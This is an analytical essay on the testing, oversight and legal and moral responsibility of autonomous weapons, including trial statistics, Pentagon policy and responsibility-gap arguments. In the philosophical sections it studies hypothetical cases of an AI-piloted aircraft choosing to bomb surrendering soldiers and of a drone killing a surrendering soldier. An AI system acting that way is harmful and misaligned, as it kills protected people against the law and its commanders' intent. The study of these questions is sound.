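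The directive sets rules for weapons that attack without an operator's approval, yet a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites it for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes autonomy more openly. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that, in the doctrine, the Pentagon expects AI to start actions while humans monitor and says that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

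DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the department should drop the word "loop" because people can draw the loop wherever they like. For example, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes steering the car, but on the loop if it includes only speed and distance. DiNapoli also argues that the department already applies a standard of meaningful human control, though disjointedly.

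Several of the directive's more specific rules fit that description. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input, though a drone without a radio link can only stop. The directive doesn't limit the time or area, so a commander could choose an hour over open sea or a day over a town. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. Operators must be able to understand the display and know how to switch functions on and off.

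Three senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. At the first review, the officials check the design and test plans. At the second, they check the test results, training, legal review and arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service.

The Pentagon's rules set no maximum error rate. The directive calls for developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it defines an unintended attack mainly by what commanders and operators intended. On a literal reading, a drone that killed a wounded soldier in an area where its users meant to kill everyone would have worked properly. A good test score would not reveal this problem, though the legal review should catch it.

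### Exemptions and an overdue revision

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, don't need the senior review. Neither do supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at equipment and not directly at people. Phalanx appears to fit this second exemption, as does Patriot, the system that shot down the Tornado in 2003. Such weapons must still go through testing and legal review. The directive doesn't apply to mines.

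Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that the armed forces field some weapons as semi-autonomous by policy alone, although the weapons could act fully autonomously. A commander under pressure could want to let such a weapon do so. The directive forbids this without specific approval, but the weapon's design does not prevent it.

In urgent cases the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review. The waiver doesn't remove the separate duty to test.

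Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review, according to Breaking Defense. In 2023, the department told reporters that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

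On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls this the first fixed revision cycle in the directive's history. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules.

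The memorandum calls for AI to be "controllable" and defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. A drone that nobody can contact after launch fits this definition poorly, unless correcting later drones counts as correcting the system.

### From the range officer to the independent office

Several people share the job of test overseer. A range safety officer watches a single trial and can halt it immediately, and on US Army ranges anyone who sees a danger can call a cease-fire. An autonomous weapon will probably never be better supervised than in such a trial, because the officer knows where every person and target is. But halting a dangerous trial doesn't show whether the weapon is fit for war.

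Developmental testers work with the engineers to find and fix faults. Operational testers then give the weapon to ordinary troops and see how it performs in combat-like conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing. Congress created the director's office in 1983 so that someone outside the programmes would judge their weapons. The director approves the operational test plans of major programmes and reports to the defense secretary and to Congress.

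By law, a major programme can't move to full-rate production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The report doesn't have to be favourable. The director can delay a weapon and embarrass its sponsor, but someone else decides whether to buy it. Cheap drones may get less scrutiny, because the director approves test plans only for major programmes and others the office chooses to oversee.

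In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous size. The order described the functions it removed as redundant or not required by law. The office's staffing at the end of 2026 is less clear. The 2023 directive, written when the office was larger, gives it a long list of duties for autonomous weapons, from setting standards for realistic tests to deciding when a change requires new ones.

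The Pentagon's Responsible AI division is also short of staff. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, reported in October 2026 that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the watchdog surveyed officials from ten AI projects, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Without monitoring, nobody will learn whether the test results still hold in the field. The sample was small, since the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

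### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose an overseer wants to show that a weapon makes a wrongful attack in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, each trial would have a 0.999 chance of going well, and *n* independent trials would all go well with probability 0.999ⁿ. The overseer needs enough trials to bring that down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

After about 3,000 trials without a failure, the overseer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The 95% means that a weapon with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would produce such a record only about one time in twenty, not that there is a 95% chance the weapon is safe.

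Failures raise the number quickly:

| Wrongful attacks seen in the tests | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |

Even a weapon that errs only once in 10,000 engagements has about a 26% chance of failing this test by making at least one error in 2,995 trials. The sponsor will then want to extend the test to 4,740 trials. If the rules allow this, a weapon whose error rate is exactly at the limit passes about 8% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions raise that chance again. So the overseer has to fix the number of trials and the permitted failures before testing starts.

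Small tests establish very little. If a weapon completes thirty trials without a wrongful attack, its true rate of wrongful attacks could still be almost one in ten engagements. A test of ten flights, the size of the Bakhmut trial, could not rule out a rate of one in four even if every flight were clean.

Only trials that include something the weapon must not hit, such as a civilian vehicle, help establish how often it attacks wrongly. If 300 of 3,000 trials do, and the weapon makes no wrongful attacks, the test shows a rate below about 1 in 100 such encounters. Showing a rate below about 1 in 1,000 would require all 3,000 trials to include one.

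The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers run 60 scenarios 50 times each, and the software responds the same way every time a scenario is repeated. The 3,000 results then amount to only 60 independent trials, which can't rule out an error rate of nearly 5%.

### Terrain, deception and updates

A weapon's average error rate across all tests can hide a much higher rate in one setting. For example, a weapon might never err in the desert but make a wrongful attack in 1 of every 100 engagements in towns. If testers ran 2,940 trials in the desert and 60 in towns, the weapon would have a 55% chance of making no errors. That record would seem to rule out an error rate above 1 in 1,000, but a commander who then sent the weapon into a town would get a rate ten times as high.

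Enemies make this worse because they look for the cases in which a weapon fails. If a certain pattern of heat on a roof makes a weapon mistake a bus for a missile launcher, random trials might never include that pattern, but an enemy who discovers it can use it every day. Testers can hire people to play the enemy, as the directive's rule on countermeasures implies. This helps them find weaknesses, but the share of tricks that work on a test range doesn't predict how often a real enemy will find one that works.

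Strictly speaking, testers must start counting trials again after a software update, because the earlier 3,000 tested a different program. The directive requires them to check that no change has weakened critical safety features, and to use simulation where feasible. They can also replay old sensor recordings through the new software, which is cheap and would catch many new faults. But the recordings cover only situations from earlier tests, and simulations are limited to what their programmers thought of.

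The directive also calls for testers to confirm that users can reprogram the weapon quickly. This makes sense because an army must be able to correct a fault or respond to a new decoy. But a weapon updated every month would need about 36,000 live trials a year to renew the claim in full. The overseer will have to judge how much of the old evidence still applies, and should probably tell the commander that this is a judgement.

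### Whether an overseer can refuse

The officials in this chain can formally withhold approval, but whether they will depends partly on who they work for. The Pentagon is moving the testing of autonomous weapons closer to the people who want them in service. It plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists one office for both technology development and developmental testing, and a task force for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own operational test authority, though the House may not accept it.

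Combining these jobs has some advantages. Testers who work beside the engineers find faults sooner, and people who will have to use a weapon have good reason to want it to work. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. But soldiers notice a weapon that misses or fires on them much sooner than one that kills the wrong person. A commander who has promised results by a deadline also has a reason to accept weak evidence that the weapon won't kill the wrong people.

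A memo on systems for shooting down drones, which Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, shows how the pressure can work. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that any rejected request must come with a signed explanation. Officials must count delay as a risk, and if they don't answer within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. The department's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that the memo doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

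Counting delay as a risk is reasonable, since troops may die at a base without drone defences, and asking for reasons is fair. But if only refusal requires a signature, an unsure official has an incentive to approve. Sterz and colleagues' warning about overseers who must report every override also applies here. The simplest remedy would be to require the same signed explanation for approval.

The overseer is also in a stronger position if the standard is set before the results come in. If everyone has agreed that the system must complete 3,000 trials without a failure, an overseer who sees two failures can report them as a result, and the sponsor has to argue for changing the standard. With a standard like "acceptable levels", the overseer has to defend a personal opinion against a superior.

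Somebody still has to act on the report, and before 2003 the Army did not act in time on its Patriot test results.

### Certifying the weapon instead of the attack

Some lawyers would rely much more on testing. Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that "meaningful human certification" should replace meaningful human control. People would check the weapon before use, and no one would have to control each attack.

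Heller compares autonomous weapons with real soldiers, while critics tend to compare them with a calm, rational person who sees the battlefield accurately. Psychologists have found that fear, fatigue and bias distort people's decisions, especially in danger, and Heller thinks machines will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do. Heller also argues that the machine doesn't decide anything. It carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so people make the decision to kill when they choose what it will attack. If so, it makes sense to put the human check at that point too.

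Much of the evidence so far supports the first part of this. The crew of the Vincennes misread their instruments, and the Australian trainees often shot at a stranger holding a camera. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds adds little to what a good certificate would provide.

The most serious difficulty is that a certificate describes a weapon's behaviour in a class of situations, while the legal test applies to a particular attack. Proportionality depends on how many civilians the attacker expects that attack to harm, and on what destroying the target would achieve at the time. A bridge may be vital one day and useless the next, after the enemy has crossed it. No number of trials can establish the target's value in advance, because it depends on the state of the war and not on the weapon.

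Heller could reply that people weigh these things badly too, and that a commander could give the weapon limits for each mission. That is a good reply, but it still relies on the commander's judgment. Certification can remove the need for a person to approve each shot at a missile over open sea, but for each use someone still has to decide that the conditions resemble the tested ones and that the target is worth the expected harm.

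Certifying that a weapon does better than soldiers may also be expensive. If a machine makes one wrongful attack per 1,000 engagements and soldiers make two, testers would need about 18,500 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% error level. Where soldiers do very badly, as with the camera, a few dozen trials might be enough.

### What a commander needs from the tests

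The directive tells combatant commanders to use a weapon in a manner consistent with its testing, so they need to know how it was tested as well as that it passed. Suppose a weapon is designed to attack military trucks, and a commander expects 40 civilian vehicles to pass through the area in the next hour. The test report lists 600 encounters with civilian vehicles by day and 30 at night, with no wrongful attacks in either set.

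By day, the tests rule out an error rate above about 0.5% per vehicle, so the commander should allow for up to 0.2 wrongful attacks on average, or roughly an 18% chance of at least one. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the military advantage. At night, the tests rule out only rates above 9.5%, so the average could be as high as nearly four wrongful attacks. The weapon may be just as accurate at night, but the commander has almost no evidence that it is and should wait for morning, close the road or use something else.

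A summary that reported "630 encounters, no errors" would have hidden this. The commander also needs to know which software version the testers used, which decoys they tried, and what the weapon does when it loses its link or can't identify something.

Field records could add to this evidence, but they will tend to understate errors, because a weapon's killing of a farmer may go unreported even though somebody will notice a tank it missed.

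### When the supplier has doubts

A weapon's supplier may know better than anyone how often its software fails. In January 2026 the Pentagon moved to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions". An appeals court has upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a headline accompanying C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

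Trump's June memorandum went further by requiring that no company be able to block or disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. It also directs agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against this policy. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many people see the termination clause as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

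So a supplier can refuse to sell, though it can lose its contracts for doing so. Its judgement of reliability doesn't bind a commander, who can use another company's model. This arrangement can reasonably be defended, because a company doesn't answer to voters for a war and can't see the battlefield, and an enemy could also try to use any switch that lets the company disable a weapon.

A use can be lawful in principle even if a model can't do it reliably, and "any lawful use" settles only who decides how the model is used. If a supplier has warned that its model isn't reliable enough to choose targets, a commander who lets it choose them will find it hard to argue that the resulting deaths were unforeseeable. The warning would be more useful if the supplier shared the evidence behind it. For example, if the company's engineers know which scenes make the model mistake a civilian for a soldier,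 a test overseer can test the model on those scenes.

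## Philosophical tests of adequate control: responsibility, reasons and dignity

A commander who ignores a supplier's warning about a weapon is fairly easy to blame. Philosophers have worried more about cases in which everyone was careful and the weapon still caused wrongful harm. If no one can justly be held responsible for that harm, they call it a responsibility gap. Much of the philosophy of human control is an attempt to close these gaps or to show that they matter less than they seem to.

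### Sparrow's argument

The fullest statement of the worry, as The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* notes, comes from Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots* (Article 36 later used the same title). Sparrow imagines an aircraft, flown by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knows what it is doing and has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes trial, so who should face trial here? The argument runs roughly as follows:

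1. A side can fight justly only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We can't justly hold the programmers responsible for what such a machine chooses to do.
3. We can't justly hold the commander responsible either.
4. We can't hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

The argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. Sparrow means machines that have something like beliefs and desires and revise them as they learn. In 2007 Sparrow thought existing weapons were more like long-range artillery, whose users remain responsible when a shell goes astray. The Phalanx gun is clearly like artillery in this respect, and the drones tested near Bakhmut probably are too.

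### Must someone answer for every death?

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect. He argues that we treat an enemy "like vermin" if nobody will answer for killing them, and that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Responsibility also matters in practice because courts can't enforce the laws of war if there is nobody to prosecute.

But people already die in war without anyone being to blame. Heller imagines children who creep up behind a soldier and jab toy guns into the soldier's back. The soldier turns and shoots before seeing who they are. The philosopher Vincent Müller, whom Heller quotes, concludes that a principle allowing no responsibility gaps is "untenable in practice". Sparrow accepts that accidents happen and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

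It matters whether we count the share or the number of wrongful deaths that nobody is to blame for. Suppose that in 1,000 engagements soldiers wrongfully kill 20 people, five through crimes or carelessness and 15 through honest mistakes. In the same engagements, a machine wrongfully kills five, and nobody is to blame for any of them. The machine raises the share from 75% to 100% but lowers the number from 15 to five. Sparrow's principle seems to condemn the machine, though most people living near the fighting would presumably prefer it. So responsibility is probably one important consideration among several rather than an absolute condition, at least if the machine really is safer.

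### The programmer and the commander

Sparrow thinks it is fair to blame programmers only if they were negligent. If they disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, its users took on that risk. A weapon that learns will eventually make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

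Disclosure, however, shifts responsibility rather than removing it. Heller gives the example of a weapon that kills a group of policemen because it mistakes their uniforms for military ones. If the programmer knew of this weakness and the officer who activated the weapon did not, a court could convict the programmer of aiding a war crime. If the programmer had told the officer, responsibility would shift to the officer. Even when nobody foresaw a failure, engineers who let a weapon keep learning in the field chose to make it unpredictable. They are still to blame for the harm it does, just as someone who lets a tiger loose in a town is to blame for its bites despite being unable to predict whom it will bite.

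The same reply works against much of the third premise. Sparrow says a commander's orders influence but don't determine what an autonomous machine does, so the commander would be blamed for decisions the machine made. He compares the machine to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape the commander's control but too immature to be responsible. Yet we do blame adults who send armed children into a village, whatever the children then decide to do.

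Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that an officer agree in advance to answer for whatever the weapon does, as a condition of holding a prestigious post. This partly meets Sparrow's concern about fairness, since the officer volunteered. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty, just as a mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence doesn't become guilty of his crime. The agreement can create worthwhile duties to explain what happened, apologise, compensate the family or resign. It also gives the officer a good reason to ask for better tests before signing. The consent has to be real, though, and a lieutenant ordered to sign consents less freely than a general who wanted the job.

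Responsibility could also belong to an organisation as a whole. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command can determine who is responsible for such weapons. Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, divides responsibility into parts. After a wrongful attack, the manufacturer might have to compensate the victims while the commander's career suffers and somebody else faces criminal charges. To divide these burdens fairly, Smith borrows the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", under which people choose the rules without knowing whether they will be the company executive or the young lieutenant. They would therefore not choose rules that protect the executive and leave every burden to the lieutenant.

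Smith, who has taught ethics to American naval officers, describes computer simulations of combat that include no civilians but influence which weapons the forces buy. The people who left civilians out may have contributed to later deaths. No war crimes court would convict them, but Smith's scheme at least gives institutions a way to hold them accountable.

The scheme shows how to attach consequences to a wrongful death, but not that anyone deserves them, which was Sparrow's question. This matters little when the consequence is compensation, but it is a serious problem when the consequence is prison.

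### Punishing a machine

Few people dispute the fourth premise. Sparrow assumes that only something that can suffer in a way that could move us to pity can be punished. A robot doesn't suffer this way when we dismantle it or lock it in a cupboard, so on his view neither is punishment. If robots could suffer this way, sending them to war in place of soldiers would still put beings that can suffer at risk.

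Engineers who rewrite a drone's software after a massacre are repairing the drone, and the victims' families are unlikely to see the repair as justice, even if punishment may aim at deterrence or reform instead of suffering. Heller does mention a small group of lawyers who believe that a weapon could act with criminal intent.

A better objection concerns how the third and fourth premises fit together. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's case rests on incoherent assumptions, and Heller's view that a weapon only carries out people's rules suggests a similar conclusion. It is odd that a machine too simple to bear blame should be sophisticated enough to relieve its commander of blame. Sparrow needs the machine to fall between a simple tool and a responsible agent, like the child.

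It seems better to set aside whether the machine has a mind, because a commander's blame depends mainly on what the commander could foresee and prevent. A responsibility gap can therefore arise with a simple weapon that has a hidden fault, and need not arise with a very intelligent one that behaves predictably. On this view, gaps are real, but better testing makes them rarer by helping commanders foresee more.

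### Command responsibility in law

Military law already has a doctrine for holding commanders responsible for what others do. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a military commander is guilty of subordinates' crimes if three things are true:

- The commander had effective control over the people who committed them.
- The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing crimes or were about to.
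- The commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or to have the offenders punished.

In the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that prosecutors don't have to name the soldiers who committed a crime if they can show that the offenders belonged to a unit under the commander's control.

The doctrine fits a machine badly because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. War crimes require a guilty state of mind, usually intent or knowledge, and nearly all lawyers agree that a weapon has neither. If no human operator had a guilty state of mind, there is no crime for the commander to answer for. Effective control over soldiers also means being able to give them orders and have them obey, but a commander cannot discipline a drone and may have no contact with it after launch. The doctrine still applies as usual if a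 human subordinate uses the drone to commit a crime.

A careless commander is harder to convict when a drone kills prisoners than when a subordinate does. If a sergeant shoots prisoners, the sergeant is guilty, and so is the captain who should have seen it coming and did nothing. If a drone kills the same prisoners because of a flaw described in a test report that the captain never bothered to read, no subordinate has committed a crime. A prosecutor would have to charge the captain directly, and proving that the captain should have known about the flaw would not be enough to convict.

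Heller thinks critics exaggerate such gaps and compares the drone's error with a soldier's honest mistake, such as taking an ambulance for a tank. That mistake isn't a war crime either, even if the soldier was grossly negligent. The comparison is right for mistakes, but it leaves out the sergeant. Little changes if machines mostly replace soldiers who make honest mistakes, but if they replace soldiers who murder prisoners, there may be fewer murders, though the remaining killings will be harder to prosecute.

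Heller also points out that a commander can plead ignorance only once, because after a drone has killed one surrendering soldier, anyone who sends it out again unchanged knows the risk. This holds provided that somebody finds out why the first soldier died. Heller adds that when many people build and operate a weapon, it is more likely that at least one of them knew about the flaw.

A captain who didn't read the report is morally at fault even if a judge must acquit. States could close this particular gap between moral and legal responsibility by making such negligence a crime.

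### The moral crumple zone

An organisation can also appear to close a responsibility gap by blaming the nearest human operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, because the operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

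Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded the reactor had too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error". The operators did make the accident much worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe that set it off.

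The closest military parallel is probably the Patriot tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for not stopping a missile within seconds of its launch. Naming a supervisor guarantees that somebody will take the blame, but it gives that person no extra time or information. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, warns of the same problem in disaster relief, where one person may oversee a swarm of rescue drones. Longo thinks blame tends to fall on the nearest operator unless organisations explicitly assign responsibility to particular roles.

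The idea also casts doubt on accepting responsibility in advance. An army could have junior officers sign for each drone and treat every wrongful death as settled once it has disciplined the officer. Whether the officer is a crumple zone depends on what he or she could have done. It is fair to blame a captain who had a week to decide, a full test report and the power to refuse.

### Whom people blame

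Sparrow expected most people to find it absurd to blame a machine. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants read a story based on Sparrow's, in which a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory and the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was an experienced human for half of the participants and an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions" for the rest. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

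They thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, by about 1.2 standard deviations in Germany, 0.8 in Japan and 0.6 in the United States. Even so, Americans and Germans rated the AI's moral responsibility above the middle of the scale, and the Japanese rating was close to the middle. In all three countries the general received more blame for sending the AI than for sending the human. The average for pilot and general together hardly changed, so some of the blame that people withheld from the AI seems to have gone to the general.

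Kneer and Christen later write that people partly excuse commanders who work with an autonomous system. This claim is hard to reconcile with these ratings. They may mean that the general who sent the AI still received less blame than the human pilot. They also cite another experiment, in which people who delegated a task to a machine escaped punishment more easily than people who delegated it to a human.

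The experiment used one story, and its wording may have encouraged people to treat the AI as an agent. Participants also had nobody else to blame, because the questions didn't mention the programmers or the officials who approved the system.

These findings help to predict what will happen after an atrocity. The public will want someone to blame, and a government that finds this inconvenient may be able to direct some of the anger at the software. The findings don't establish who is actually responsible. If Sparrow is right, it is unfair to blame the general, even though people in three countries agree in doing so. If he is wrong, they are right to blame the general but still mistaken to blame the machine.

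### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to work out what kind of control is needed for blame to be fair. They start from a theory of free will in which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and is truly their own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces can fail the first requirement, because they may see a good reason to cross the street and be unable to act on it. Someone who has been brainwashed fails the second, because the reasons they respond to are another person's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both requirements to a weapon and the people around it, and treat each as necessary for meaningful human control.

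The tracking condition requires the whole system, including the people in it, to demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. A system can meet this condition however much software lies between the person and the effect. Its behavior must vary with those reasons, so it must hold fire on a surrendering soldier but could shoot the same soldier if he were attacking. A system can get the right answer many times without tracking the relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently very well, by checking for snow in the background.

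The tracing condition is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must meet both of these requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use might have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person has to understand what the weapon can do and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers know that a drone can't recognise surrender but assume that the army is responsible for how it is used. The commander accepts responsibility for the drone but believes it can recognise surrender. There is a responsibility gap even though everyone has acted in good faith.

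Responsibility can be traced back to an earlier decision. Drunk drivers may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink. Similarly, a commander can be responsible for an attack that nobody could stop when it happened. This depends largely on what the commander understood beforehand, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders currently understand enough. They cite a former war crimes prosecutor, Dan Saxon, who listed what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether an enemy could take over its software and how well its operators are trained.

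### A patrol drone and a surrendering soldier

Imagine an armed drone patrolling a strip of ground beside a supply road. An enemy soldier steps out of the trees, drops a rifle and raises both hands. The drone's software is good at recognising rifles and uniforms, but it misses one surrender in five, and it misses this one. What happens next depends on how the army has arranged human control:

| | Rushed approver | Informed commander on the loop | Strict limits before launch |
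|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The operator has eight drones to watch and no test report | The commander has read the test report and watches one drone | Planners allow attacks only on armoured vehicles, within the strip, for one hour |
| The encounter | A still image from before the rifle fell, the word "hostile" and four seconds to answer | Thirty seconds of live video and a working stop button | Nobody is watching |
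| The result | The operator approves and the soldier dies | The commander stops the attack | The drone ignores the soldier, who isn't a vehicle |

The rushed approval fails the tracking test. If the soldier had been charging with the rifle, the operator would have seen the same image and pressed the same button, so the surrender made no difference to the decision. The operator also fails the tracing test. They may expect to be blamed, but they don't know that the image is out of date or that the software misses surrenders. The officer who gave one person eight drones and four seconds might well know both. If so, the death traces back to that officer, and an inquiry that blames only the operator treats the operator as a moral crumple zone.

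In the second arrangement, the drone and the commander together track the surrender, although the drone alone does not. If the commander catches 95% of the surrenders that the software misses, about one surrendering soldier in 100 dies. If the commander had to watch five drones and caught only half, one in ten would die. These figures assume that the commander's mistakes are independent of the software's, which is optimistic, since smoke could hide the raised hands from both. Tracing is straightforward because the commander knows what the drone gets wrong and whose job it is to notice.

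The third arrangement protects the soldier without recognising a surrender. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this kind of solution. For example, a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under control if engineers gave it a separate lane. But the drone would still destroy an armoured vehicle whose crew was waving a white flag, so this solution protects only some of the people who might surrender. The soldier on foot survives because the planners limited the drone's targets. If they had let it attack people, the limits on place and time would not have protected the soldier.

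### Measuring responsiveness, and whose reasons count

The tracking condition is hard to test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for responsiveness that people can verify, but don't say how reliable it has to be. Test overseers could stage pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the soldier's hands are up. But even a perfect record would cover only the kinds of surrender they staged. Real soldiers also wave a shirt, lie face down, or are too badly hurt to move. And if all the volunteers wore orange safety vests, the drone might have learned to spare people in orange vests, just as the other software had learned to look for snow.

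The human part of the system is even harder to test because testers can't easily reproduce the fear and tiredness that might keep a commander from noticing raised hands.

The other difficulty is deciding whose reasons the weapon should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, so they could be those of the designers, the commander or the lawmakers, who may disagree. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that if a commander deliberately uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack, the weapon is still under meaningful human control because it does what the commander wants, and the commander is plainly guilty. By this standard, as by Wood's, the Bakhmut drones may have been under control.

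This is consistent, because they say that control is necessary but not sufficient for a weapon's use to be good. But two people can then agree on every fact of an attack and still disagree about whether the weapon was under control, because one judges it by the commander's reasons and the other by the law's. Anyone who wants to use tracking as a standard for weapons first has to specify which reasons the weapon should track. The laws of war are an obvious minimum. They prohibit attacking a surrendering soldier, so testers can check whether a weapon holds its fire. But testers have no agreed response to check for when an attack on a bridge would kill civilians, because the laws don't specify precisely how many deaths are acceptable.

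### Dignity and mercy

Some critics would reject an autonomous weapon even if it passed all of these tests and killed fewer people by mistake than soldiers do. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that taking a life is so grave that a human should "decide afresh" each time. Heyns, whom Heller quotes, thought that a machine which decides whom to kill treats a person as an object. The philosopher Peter Asaro likewise wants a human to decide whether to start each attack, close to the time it happens.

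This requires more than a human in the loop. The operator with four seconds approved the killing but never considered the person in the picture, so the soldier was hardly better off than if the drone had acted alone. The same is true of the officer in Gaza who spent 20 seconds on each name.

Heller replies that most killing in modern war would fail this test. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows nothing about the individuals below. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, attacks any submarine it finds within range. Many American drone strikes have targeted unidentified men because their behaviour resembled that of militants. In a similar exchange, Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016) raises the objection that using autonomous weapons fails to respect enemy soldiers in the way that using accepted weapons does, and a reply, *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the difference is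 illusory.

Heller's examples vary in strength. The men in those drone strikes were nameless, but somebody watched them and decided that they in particular should die. Somebody also chose the building that the bomber hit. Heyns could consistently say that these people judged badly or knew too little, but that this still differs from nobody judging at all. The torpedo is a much better example. It can kill a whole crew whom no one has considered individually, and few people think it should be illegal. Defenders of the dignity argument must either condemn the torpedo or explain why choosing a target by its type is acceptable for a submarine but not for a person.

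Human beings can also show mercy. Heller retells a story from the Second World War about British soldiers at Anzio, in Italy, who saw a German soldier enjoying the spring weather in full view. They were entitled to kill him, but frightened him away instead. Their sergeant was annoyed, because the man could now tell his friends where their trenches were. Heller largely sides with the sergeant, since the man might have gone on to kill others.

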